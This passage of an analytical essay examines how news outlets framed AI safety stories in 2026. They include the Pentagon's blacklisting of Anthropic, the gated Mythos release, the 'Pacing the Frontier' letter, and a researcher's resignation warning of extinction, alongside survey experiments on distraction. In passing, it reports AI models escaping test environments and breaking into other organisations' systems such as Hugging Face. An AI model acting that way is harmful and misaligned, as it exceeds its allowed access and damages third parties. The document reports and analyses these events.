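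Some customers also took sides. Bulldog Reporter, a public relations publication, describes a "QuitGPT" campaign whose slogan, "ChatGPT takes Trump's killer robot deal", turned a complicated contract into a moral ultimatum. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes this as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its commercial interest may coincide, as the company has always claimed. A temporary top ranking is weak evidence for that, particularly since many people may have downloaded Claude to punish OpenAI.

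The first reports overstated the reach of the penalty because they repeated Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. A week later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude within the department's own contracts, so most customers were unaffected. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post he had written on the day of the ban.

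Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against the government in August. *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* (Huamani, 2026) quoted her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example" of the company for criticising them. In Washington, an appeals panel refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it two to one in September.

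Opposing outlets again described the same event after the September ruling. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Defense News, opened by describing the ruling as a victory for Trump and Hegseth in a battle "over safety guardrails". On the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman's *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026) summarised the decision as confirming that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions "could interfere with essential military operations".

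Eastman's version is close to the majority's reasoning. Defense News reported that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. In this frame, the safety policy is the hazard. Lin had seen no reasonable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

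### A model that few people could use

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave access to a limited group of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own software before attackers did.

The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) presents hacking as the problem and a limited release as the remedy. The article's opening attributes the warning about this danger to Anthropic. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, a partner in the launch, presented the same event as an addition to its catalogue in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), though it also explained that the two companies were taking a "deliberately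 cautious" approach. "Limits" and "now offers" were both accurate, and together they are a good example of valence framing.

A third version emphasised scarcity. Build Fast with AI began its guide to the model, *Claude Mythos* (2026), by telling readers that the most capable AI in the world "is not available for you to use". The line is a strong example for people who suspect that safety warnings work as advertising, though it came from a website trying to attract readers, not from Anthropic.

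Journalists mostly had to rely on the company's account of how dangerous the model was, since few outsiders could try it. In one independent reaction, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that restricting the model "sounds necessary to me", citing the thousands of serious vulnerabilities it had already found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Software makers could check whether those vulnerabilities existed, but there is no comparable way to check a forecast of extinction.

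No public figure took the role that Hegseth had played in February, and the coverage largely kept to Anthropic's framing. On 8 April, the day after Anthropic presented itself as protecting the world's software, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the company's designation as a national security risk. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) covered the decision purely as a legal contest.

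The restricted release of Mythos may have prompted administration officials to consider government oversight of advanced models before release, according to a May report by Build Fast with AI, which is not a strong source on politics. The restriction was temporary. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations and, according to mythos.one, a website about the model, released the successors Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 passed high-risk questions to an older model. April reports that a company was withholding something too dangerous to sell therefore described the first two months of a staged release.

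### "Pace" becomes "slow"

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies that build advanced AI. They included Amodei and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. By early August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it, the letter had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who by then had his own company. Few employees of the leading companies had signed the 2023 pause letter.

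Their request was narrower than that letter's. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research done by AI systems themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they were not asking for a stop or a pause.

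Other headlines used plainer wording. SiliconANGLE's used the verb "slow", and that of Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, referred to "an AI slowdown plan". Nolan's first sentence restored the condition that the tools were for use "if it ever becomes necessary". A reader of the headlines might not guess that someone who thinks AI should currently go faster could still have signed, because preparing such tools is different from using them.

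Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) supplied a cause, the incentives that companies face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would prefer to cooperate. Suppose that two companies each score the possible outcomes from 1 to 4:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 3 | 1 |
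| **Company races** | 4 | 2 |

If its rival slows down, a company scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down too; if its rival races, it scores 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Both companies therefore race and end up with 2 each, although they could have had 3 each. An agreement that each side can verify and enforce would remove the two unequal outcomes, which is why people who run AI companies might ask a government for help with slowing down, something they could in principle do alone. This also offers an answer to Gary Marcus's 2023 question of why anyone who believed in an existential risk would work on AI. The answer depends on the scores, because a company that thought racing would probably kill everybody would not rate it above slowing down.

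A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed a security breach during the testing of its models, which Altman said was the first he had experienced "viscerally". Altman, whom Axios called a leading proponent of acceleration, later conceded on a podcast that companies might "have to pace the rate of AI development" while society adapted. According to Lichtenberg, no episode before September drew an immediate response from both political parties.

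### When was safety the subject?

Safeguards reached the headlines and opening paragraphs far more readily in the Pentagon dispute than in Altman's dismissal. Both stories involved powerful people, sudden reversals and a great deal of money, so drama alone doesn't push safety into the background. The difference is probably due to what the parties had put in writing. OpenAI's directors published a phrase about candour, so reporters who wanted to write about safety had to rely on sources and inference. Amodei published two exceptions, with a reason for each, before the penalties were imposed, so even journalists who thought he was wrong had to report what he had refused to do.

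Leike's resignation counts against this explanation, because he too put his complaint in writing. But he objected to a company's culture, which outsiders couldn't see, whereas most people can picture the government reading their browsing history. Mythos fits the same pattern, since almost everyone has software that could be hacked.

Publishing a specific claim gave a company some control over whether coverage was about safety, but much less over what readers took safety to mean. Hegseth called Anthropic's policy "woke AI", and many people first heard of it that way. In April nobody offered a rival description of Mythos, so Anthropic's own prevailed. The July letter had no prominent opponent either, but it used an unfamiliar verb, which headline writers replaced.

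Seven episodes are too few to establish any of this firmly. Companies are more likely to publish a detailed statement when they want attention for their safety policies, so the statement and the coverage may share a cause. A better test would compare how the same outlets opened their stories before and after such a statement appeared.

The claims that got the most news coverage were also the ones that had least to do with catastrophe. Amodei's statement of 26 February, the most widely quoted safety document of the spring, uses the word "existential" once, in a sentence about the importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies.

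## Why did one resignation in September 2026 dominate the news?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the industry, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". More senior people had given similar warnings since 2023 but reached much smaller audiences. Coxon's warning probably spread further because he put it plainly, a senior colleague agreed the same evening and added a number, and AI models had broken into other companies' systems that summer. A single episode can't show how much each factor mattered. News reports mostly described Coxon's career correctly, but several confused who had predicted what, and by when.

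### From X to CNN

The week began with a warning from someone more senior, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. He wrote on Sunday 6 September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Coxon had spent more than two years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so his job was to make models more capable. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he gave the story to The Wall Street Journal before publishing a thread on X on Tuesday evening. He wrote in the thread that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

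Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon had a different complaint about each company. In his view, OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to do it responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake.

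Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also called the risk from existing models "low", according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was worried about AI that helps build ever more capable successors.

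Coxon posted at 8:04 p.m. on Tuesday in New York, and Hubinger replied 83 minutes later. It was already Wednesday in Europe, which is probably why some outlets dated the reply to Tuesday and others to Wednesday. X gives each post a number that encodes the time of posting, and the times given here come from the numbers in the links that Stanciuc and Marcus provide.

Two more Anthropic researchers supported Coxon. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years" and that senior employees were generally the most worried. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

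The story reached the news agencies and most large outlets on Wednesday. The Associated Press reported that neither Coxon nor the companies had responded to its questions (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). By then Coxon was talking to other journalists, and within about two days Axios, Wired, Time and CNN's Anderson Cooper had interviewed him. Somebody created a Wikipedia article about him on Wednesday, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, logged the resignation itself in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards (*Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks*, 2026).

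An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about "unprecedented risks". The spokesperson pointed to Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and said it favoured a lawful, verifiable way for companies to pace their releases together. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson did not dispute Hubinger's number or his admission that the company had no plan.

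### How large was the audience?

The number of views rose so fast that reports from the same day disagree. Harding reported 86 million on Wednesday morning in The Daily Wire's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. PBS News Hour reported more than 70 million that day in *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), presumably from an older count. By Thursday afternoon the total had passed 150 million, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). For comparison, Lichtenberg gave figures for the resignation posts of Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma.

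| Post | Views | When counted |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation | 86 million | Morning of 9 September 2026 |
| | Over 110 million | Later on 9 September |
| | Over 150 million | Afternoon of 10 September |
| Hubinger's reply | 37.2 million | 10 September |
| Leike's resignation, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Figure published in September 2026 |
| Sharma's resignation, February 2026 | About 1 million | First 48 hours |

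Coxon's post had about 150 times as many views in its first 44 hours as Sharma's had in 48. The gap may have narrowed later. *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First*, a web essay about Sharma, says that 15 million people saw his thread. If that is right, the ratio falls to about ten to one, but the essay gives no date for the count, which may include later posts.

X counts a view each time it displays a post, so someone who scrolls past the same post three times can add three views. Huamani wrote that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and other outlets repeated this. The number of people must have been lower, but nobody outside X knows by how much.

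### Why this warning and not an earlier one?

One of several explanations Lichtenberg considers in Fortune is that people inside Anthropic agreed with Coxon. Amrith Ramkumar, the Journal reporter who had the exclusive, made the same point on PBS News Hour, saying that colleagues could easily have distanced themselves from Coxon, but one of the company's top scientists endorsed him instead. Coxon told a television interviewer that people had reacted to Hubinger's post with disbelief that anyone working on the technology could think it so dangerous (transcribed in Grabien's *In the Immediate Future, There's a Chance We Could All Die*).

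Support from insiders can't be the whole explanation, because earlier warnings had it too. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, and more than 1,100 employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July 2026. But neither text gave a probability, and in neither did an official in charge of the problem admit that his employer had no plan to solve it.

Another explanation is public anger over data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. When Hinton left Google in 2023, hardly anyone was campaigning against them. According to Lichtenberg, three organisations that track American opinion found that a majority came to oppose them in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher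 electricity prices. On this view, Coxon's audience already distrusted the industry and was ready to believe the worst about it.

The timing fits this explanation only loosely. Most Americans already opposed data centres when the July letter appeared, and still did on the Sunday when Pachocki published his warning, but neither the letter nor the warning drew an audience like Coxon's. People may also dislike data centres just for raising their electricity bills, and none of the surveys Lichtenberg cites asked whether those who disliked them were more worried about extinction.

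Coxon gave a simpler explanation, telling Wired it was "basically a question of timing" and pointing to the recent incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments. Forlini agrees that the hacking of Hugging Face gave people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks that by September the hacking and AI's new mathematical results had made it easier for a warning to spread.

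The July letter also weakens this explanation, because it appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. So the public mood and the hacking may have been necessary, but they weren't enough. Unlike the letter, Coxon's warning came with a resignation, the words "kill us all" and, 83 minutes later, a number. The letter's request for tools to "deliberately pace" research was less frightening.

Planning probably helped too. Lambert notes that Coxon had coordinated the exclusive with the Journal, and that Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. He suspects that Coxon asked AI safety groups to amplify the posts, but offers no evidence. He calls the result "opportunistic media coordination" and doubts that anyone involved, including Coxon, expected it to spread so far. Many organisations try to coordinate publicity this way, but very few reach 150 million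 views.

### Availability cascades

Lichtenberg's least flattering explanation is an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People repeat a belief they have heard, the repetition makes it seem more plausible, and so more people repeat it. A cascade could spread a correct warning about AI as easily as a baseless one.

Lichtenberg also describes a related process, the information cascade, in which people reasonably copy those who went before them. A small model shows why this can mislead a crowd. Suppose that people decide one after another whether a warning is credible, and each has a private hunch that is right 70 percent of the time. The first person follows the hunch. If the second person's hunch agrees with the first person's verdict, the second follows it; if not, the evidence is evenly split and the second tosses a coin. The chances that they reach the same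 verdict are

both right: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595

both wrong: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

Once two people agree, the third should join them even against a contrary hunch, because their two verdicts together are stronger evidence than one hunch. The fourth person is in the same position, and so is everyone afterwards. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the process starts again. The crowd ends up on the right side with probability

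0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 75%

A million people who agree are therefore right 75 percent of the time, hardly better than the 70 percent one person could manage alone. Real people don't decide one after another, and some investigate for themselves. But the model supports Lichtenberg's conclusion that the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his claim more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's.

Some of the coverage looked like a cascade. Harding, Huamani and PBS News Hour all mentioned how many people had seen the posts, and those reports must have enlarged the audience further. But a cascade only explains how a story grows once it is already large. Why Coxon's grew and Sharma's didn't must be due to chance or one of the other explanations.

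View counts also can't establish a cascade of belief, because they measure only attention. Many people shared the posts because they were appalled. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied to Hubinger with an essay titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was "shocked" and suspected public relations, according to PinkNews. Others may have feared AI for years and only now felt free to say so. In that case the episode revealed beliefs more than it created them, and view counts don't show which happened.

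### What did reporters get right and wrong?

Reporters had good grounds for the basic facts of Coxon's career. Colleagues who replied to him treated him as one of their own, and the Journal had interviewed him. Huamani still attributed the work history to Coxon, writing that he "said he spent three years" at the two companies. Marcus saw false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, which he thought might come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile, and a thread that called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. Someone else described Coxon as an entry-level employee, which Marcus considered absurd because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

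The story about his shares was accurate, but it was easy to read too much into it. Axios reported it in *Scoop*, an article headlined "Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company". Coxon told Axios that Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before their shares vest, meaning that they can keep them, and that he left two months short of that. Axios also reported that he still held equity in OpenAI.

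News coverage often left out that last detail. On PBS News Hour, Ramkumar said that Coxon no longer had "skin in the game". But if frightening warnings raise the value of the whole industry, as critics believe, his OpenAI stake could benefit. The forfeited shares are good evidence that he wasn't promoting Anthropic, but weaker evidence that he wasn't promoting AI in general.

"Whistleblower" was a more serious problem. Axios, Fox Business and the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly's website, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), all used the word. It usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing, so a reader who saw only the headline would expect documents. According to Gizmodo, Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believed. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though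 he feared that it would have to.

Several smaller errors changed what the warning meant. i24NEWS called Coxon a "safety researcher", which suggests he had studied the dangers professionally. The Washington Times (2026) reported him as saying the technology was "gambling with our lives", when he had said it of the companies. In Entman's terms, this moved the cause from the companies to the technology, which left nobody to tell to stop or to hold responsible.

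Cautious reporting could also distort the message. Huamani's first report said Coxon had warned that "some" people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life". Coxon's own words were "the people building AI" and "kill us all". Huamani's longer version, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), published the next day, added that two Anthropic employees agreed with Coxon and that sceptics regard such warnings as a way to make products seem all-powerful. Neither version gave Hubinger's 10 percent, so readers who relied on the Associated Press missed the number that caused much of the uproar. Other outlets often reported it without its conditions. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) observed that most headlines had left out Hubinger's statement that current models posed little risk.

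### How Coxon acquired a forecast he never made

On 10 September the website Auton AI News published Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026). The headline combines claims from two people. Hubinger gave the 10 percent estimate, which covered the decade to September 2036. The 2030 date comes from Coxon, who wrote about what people in the industry believed could happen by the end of this decade and gave no probability. The body of the article attributes both claims correctly.

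The combination makes the forecast much more alarming. Suppose that Hubinger's risk is exactly 10 percent over ten years and is spread evenly. The end of 2030 was about 4.3 years away, so his chance of extinction by then would be

1 − 0.9^(4.3 / 10) ≈ 4.4%

The headline more than doubles this. At the same yearly risk, a 10 percent chance by the end of 2030 would imply about 22 percent over ten years. The headline probably exaggerates by even more, because Hubinger considered present systems fairly safe and was worried about future ones, which would put most of the risk in the later years.

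Other journalists made the same mistake. PBS News Hour presenter Geoff Bennett attributed the "roughly 10 percent chance" to Coxon, although he then explained well that the claim concerned much more capable future systems. Almost two weeks later, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a humorous column in The Irish Times, treated the number and the date as a single fact and put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at "almost 90 per cent".

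News reports blurred the dates in other ways too. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) put Hubinger's time period inside a quotation from Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) said three researchers had warned of destruction "this decade", then quoted one who said the end of the decade, one who said the next decade and one who said the next few years. Nolan called Hubinger's figure close to the 10 percent in a 2022 survey of AI researchers, but the survey question had no deadline. As with Ana and Ben, the imaginary forecasters who each gave 10 percent, the same number described very different amounts of danger.

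A correct headline was not hard to write. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, which also included "within next decade", had the right kind of speaker, the right period and the word "over". The full headline was only five words longer than Chen's.

### What did critics of the coverage want?

After Coxon's CNN interview, Marcus wanted journalists to separate what Coxon knew about his colleagues from what he guessed about the technology. Philip Ball thought the interviewer should have pressed Coxon on how extinction would happen, and interviewers can ask this without having a view about AI.

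Karl Bode was the harshest critic. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), he complained that Coxon and others had provided "zero evidence" and that outlets had published their claims anyway. He cited The New York Times, which he said had told listeners that a whistleblower's "rebellion" would "change everything". In his view, doomsday stories let news organisations attract clicks without challenging wealth and power.

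Bode is right that Coxon's thread contained no new evidence, but he takes the kinds of shortcuts he objects to in others. He says the press told people that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. Coxon and Hubinger had not claimed this; both were talking about systems that don't exist yet. Bode mentions Coxon's four months at Anthropic but leaves out the longer period at OpenAI, and he says Coxon had already made "a small fortune" without giving a source.

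Emily Forlini asked what readers were supposed to do. An arts reporter friend had asked for her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it", and Forlini found no answer in Coxon's posts. He didn't name a project to shut down or a leader who should resign, and he didn't supply any emails or screenshots. Forlini quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company.

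Forlini goes slightly too far when she says that Coxon suggested no new policy. Calcalist reported in *Gambling with our lives* that he had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities if companies and governments couldn't agree to slow down. His direct appeal was to other researchers, whom he asked to consider whether they should keep working. Forlini still valued the posts, because a warning without details might make it easier for other employees to speak without having to prove everything first.

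Linehan (2026) complained in The Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that coverage of the debate left people "uncomfortably short on answers". Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but reporters could have found out what Hubinger based his number on, how many of his colleagues agreed and what would change their minds. An earlier column in the same newspaper, *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* (2026), had warned that "incurious scepticism is not an adequate response" to AI. Dismissing Coxon without asking these questions would have left readers just as badly informed.

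### Are insiders' beliefs news?

The best defence of the coverage is that the beliefs of people who build AI are news, whether or not they are correct. Axios said the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but published them because it thought the public, and especially members of Congress, should know that AI's creators thought a catastrophe was possible. If the head of safety at an aircraft manufacturer said that the next model had a one in ten chance of disaster, newspapers would report it before anyone had checked the engineering. Axios made a similar comparison with Boeing in its article on how the extinction debate spread.

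This defence works because Coxon's most famous sentence is about what people believe, which reporters could check. Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed it under their own names. Even Marcus, who rejects the forecast, thought the thread was valuable because it showed what people at the companies were thinking. How many employees share the fear is less clear. Lambert estimates that a substantial group at the leading companies hold similar views, but he isn't sure they are a majority. He also thinks many employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch.

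Axios then went further, arguing that because insiders see models that the public can't, "it seems reckless not to take them seriously". This treats the insiders' belief as evidence that the danger is real, not just as an event worth reporting. Access to unreleased models gives employees better information about what AI can do, but much less about whether a future system would want to kill people or be able to. A headline such as "Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans" encourages readers to treat the belief as both news and evidence.

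Axios also noted that a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but people outside hear it as they would a 10 percent risk for a plane or a drug. A risk that high would be intolerable in those cases, and the figure would usually be based on tests. A reporter who quotes a p(doom) correctly can therefore still mislead people by not saying that it is a personal guess.

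### What careful reporting requires

Climate coverage shows the risk of the obvious solution, which is to quote one person from each side. Journalists use the term "false balance" for giving two positions equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of climate articles in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it. Climate scientists were far less evenly divided, so the coverage as a whole could mislead even if each article was fair to the people it quoted.

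The comparison doesn't transfer directly to AI, because false balance misrepresents an expert consensus, and the AI Impacts surveys found no consensus on extinction. The problem with an article that quotes Coxon and Marcus is instead that it presents two confident people and leaves out the many researchers who think catastrophe is unlikely but worth worrying about.

"AI could kill us all" also bundles together several claims, and they don't all deserve the same treatment.

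| Claim | Evidence in September 2026 | Fair treatment |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI fear it could kill everyone | Several named employees said so | Report it as fact, and say that nobody has counted how many agree |
| AI models had broken into other organisations' systems | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed it | Report it as fact, including the mistakes people made in setting up the tests |
| Today's models could kill everyone | Even Hubinger called the risk from them low | Say so near the top |
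| A future superintelligence could kill everyone within ten years | Experts disagree and nobody can measure it | Give the range of opinion and the main reasons on each side |

Balanced coverage is appropriate mainly for the claim in the last row. In the first row, giving equal space to someone who insists that the fears are a stunt would create false balance, unless that person has evidence specifically about Coxon or Hubinger. It would also be misleading to present the hacking as proof of the last claim, or to question the hacking because of doubts about extinction.

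For the last row, a reporter needs to state whose estimate it is, what outcome it covers, when the period ends and what the estimate is based on. The first three would have fitted into Chen's headline. Most of the coverage left out the basis, which takes longer to explain. Forlini's question about remedies also applies to this row, because readers can judge a proposed ban only if they know which danger it is meant to prevent.

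Reporters can also look for predictions with dates that can be checked later. According to State of AI, Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027. State of AI suggested writing this down and checking it, but an interviewer would first have to ask him what "out of control" would look like.

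## What does catastrophe coverage do to readers?

Headlines about extinction make readers somewhat more likely to think AI could cause it. In the largest experiments so far, such headlines did not consistently make readers less concerned about present harms. There is much less evidence on whether this coverage leads people to act. Polls from late September 2026 found widespread worry about AI, but much of that worry predated Coxon's resignation.

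### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one part of the distraction hypothesis, the idea that talk of existential risk makes readers less concerned about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the data.

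Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

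Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI on up to three measures:

- **Capability:** how likely they thought it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, the outcome.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome was within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

In February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans the capability question (Study 1). They then realised that people might be confusing how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact separately (Study 2). In June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions (Study 3).

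The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average answer, according to the researchers. Bold figures remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Measure | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
| | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
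| | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because the team registered 69 hypotheses. If none were true, a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time would still produce three or four positive results.

The awkward result is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened (−0.42), as the distraction hypothesis predicts. After the correction, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect) was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. That limit is arbitrary, and missing it by a thousandth is not a good reason to dismiss the result.

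Study 3 is a better reason for doubt. Its estimate was slightly positive, and the published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes the fall of 0.42 found in Study 2. But Study 3 did not repeat Study 2 exactly. Study 2's participants were half British and each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas Study 3's were all American and rated every statement. The unweighted average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be due to chance.

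Even a real fall in this measure might not mean that readers were distracted from present harms. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may give job losses a lower score by comparison, without caring any less about losing a job. In Study 2, the same headlines seemed to make people think present harms were more likely, though that result was weaker and also failed to replicate.

Participants in Study 3 rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms more likely, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, this means they thought extinction would be about as significant as harms such as bias and misinformation. Perhaps they gave any serious harm a high score, which left little room on the scale to rate extinction higher.

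These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that seeing an extinction headline makes a reader stop worrying about bias or fraud. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage. An effect too small to detect after five headlines could build up over a year, or wear off by the next morning. Because the control group read nothing, some of the rise in concern may come from reading anything alarming about AI.

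In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" draw attention away from present ones. Gilardi added that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

### Could it distract editors, funders and lawmakers?

Many critics who call catastrophe coverage a distraction are thinking more of institutions than of readers. Editors have limited space, foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time. Any of them could give less to present harms without becoming less worried about them, so a survey of the public can't settle whether institutions are being distracted.

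*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly from the Alan Turing Institute in London, describes a "visibility gap" between AI's real consequences and speculative risks. The team argues that the Statement on AI Risk and similar warnings fuelled English-language coverage of catastrophe throughout 2023, and that the same theme then came to dominate international meetings, particularly the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI. According to the team, officials there treated safety as a technical problem, while the marginalised communities that AI harms most had little say.

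Who attends such meetings matters because people define risk differently. The team gives the example of a company that discovers racial bias in its hiring software. The company may worry mostly about its reputation, while policymakers and campaigners worry about the rights of the people it rejected.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers to show what the meetings were neglecting, and sorted the harms in them into 14 categories, according to whether they affected individuals, society or the natural world. The review shows that officials had plenty of research on present harms available. It doesn't measure how much time officials spent on those harms, or whether they would have spent more if newspapers had ignored extinction.

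Events in the autumn of 2023 support both sides. Three of the four discussions of risk at the UK summit covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one covered effects on society, such as threats to democracy and fairness. But the organisers argued that other international bodies were better placed to deal with those effects. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that addressed discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. That week, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work largely on AI's present effects.

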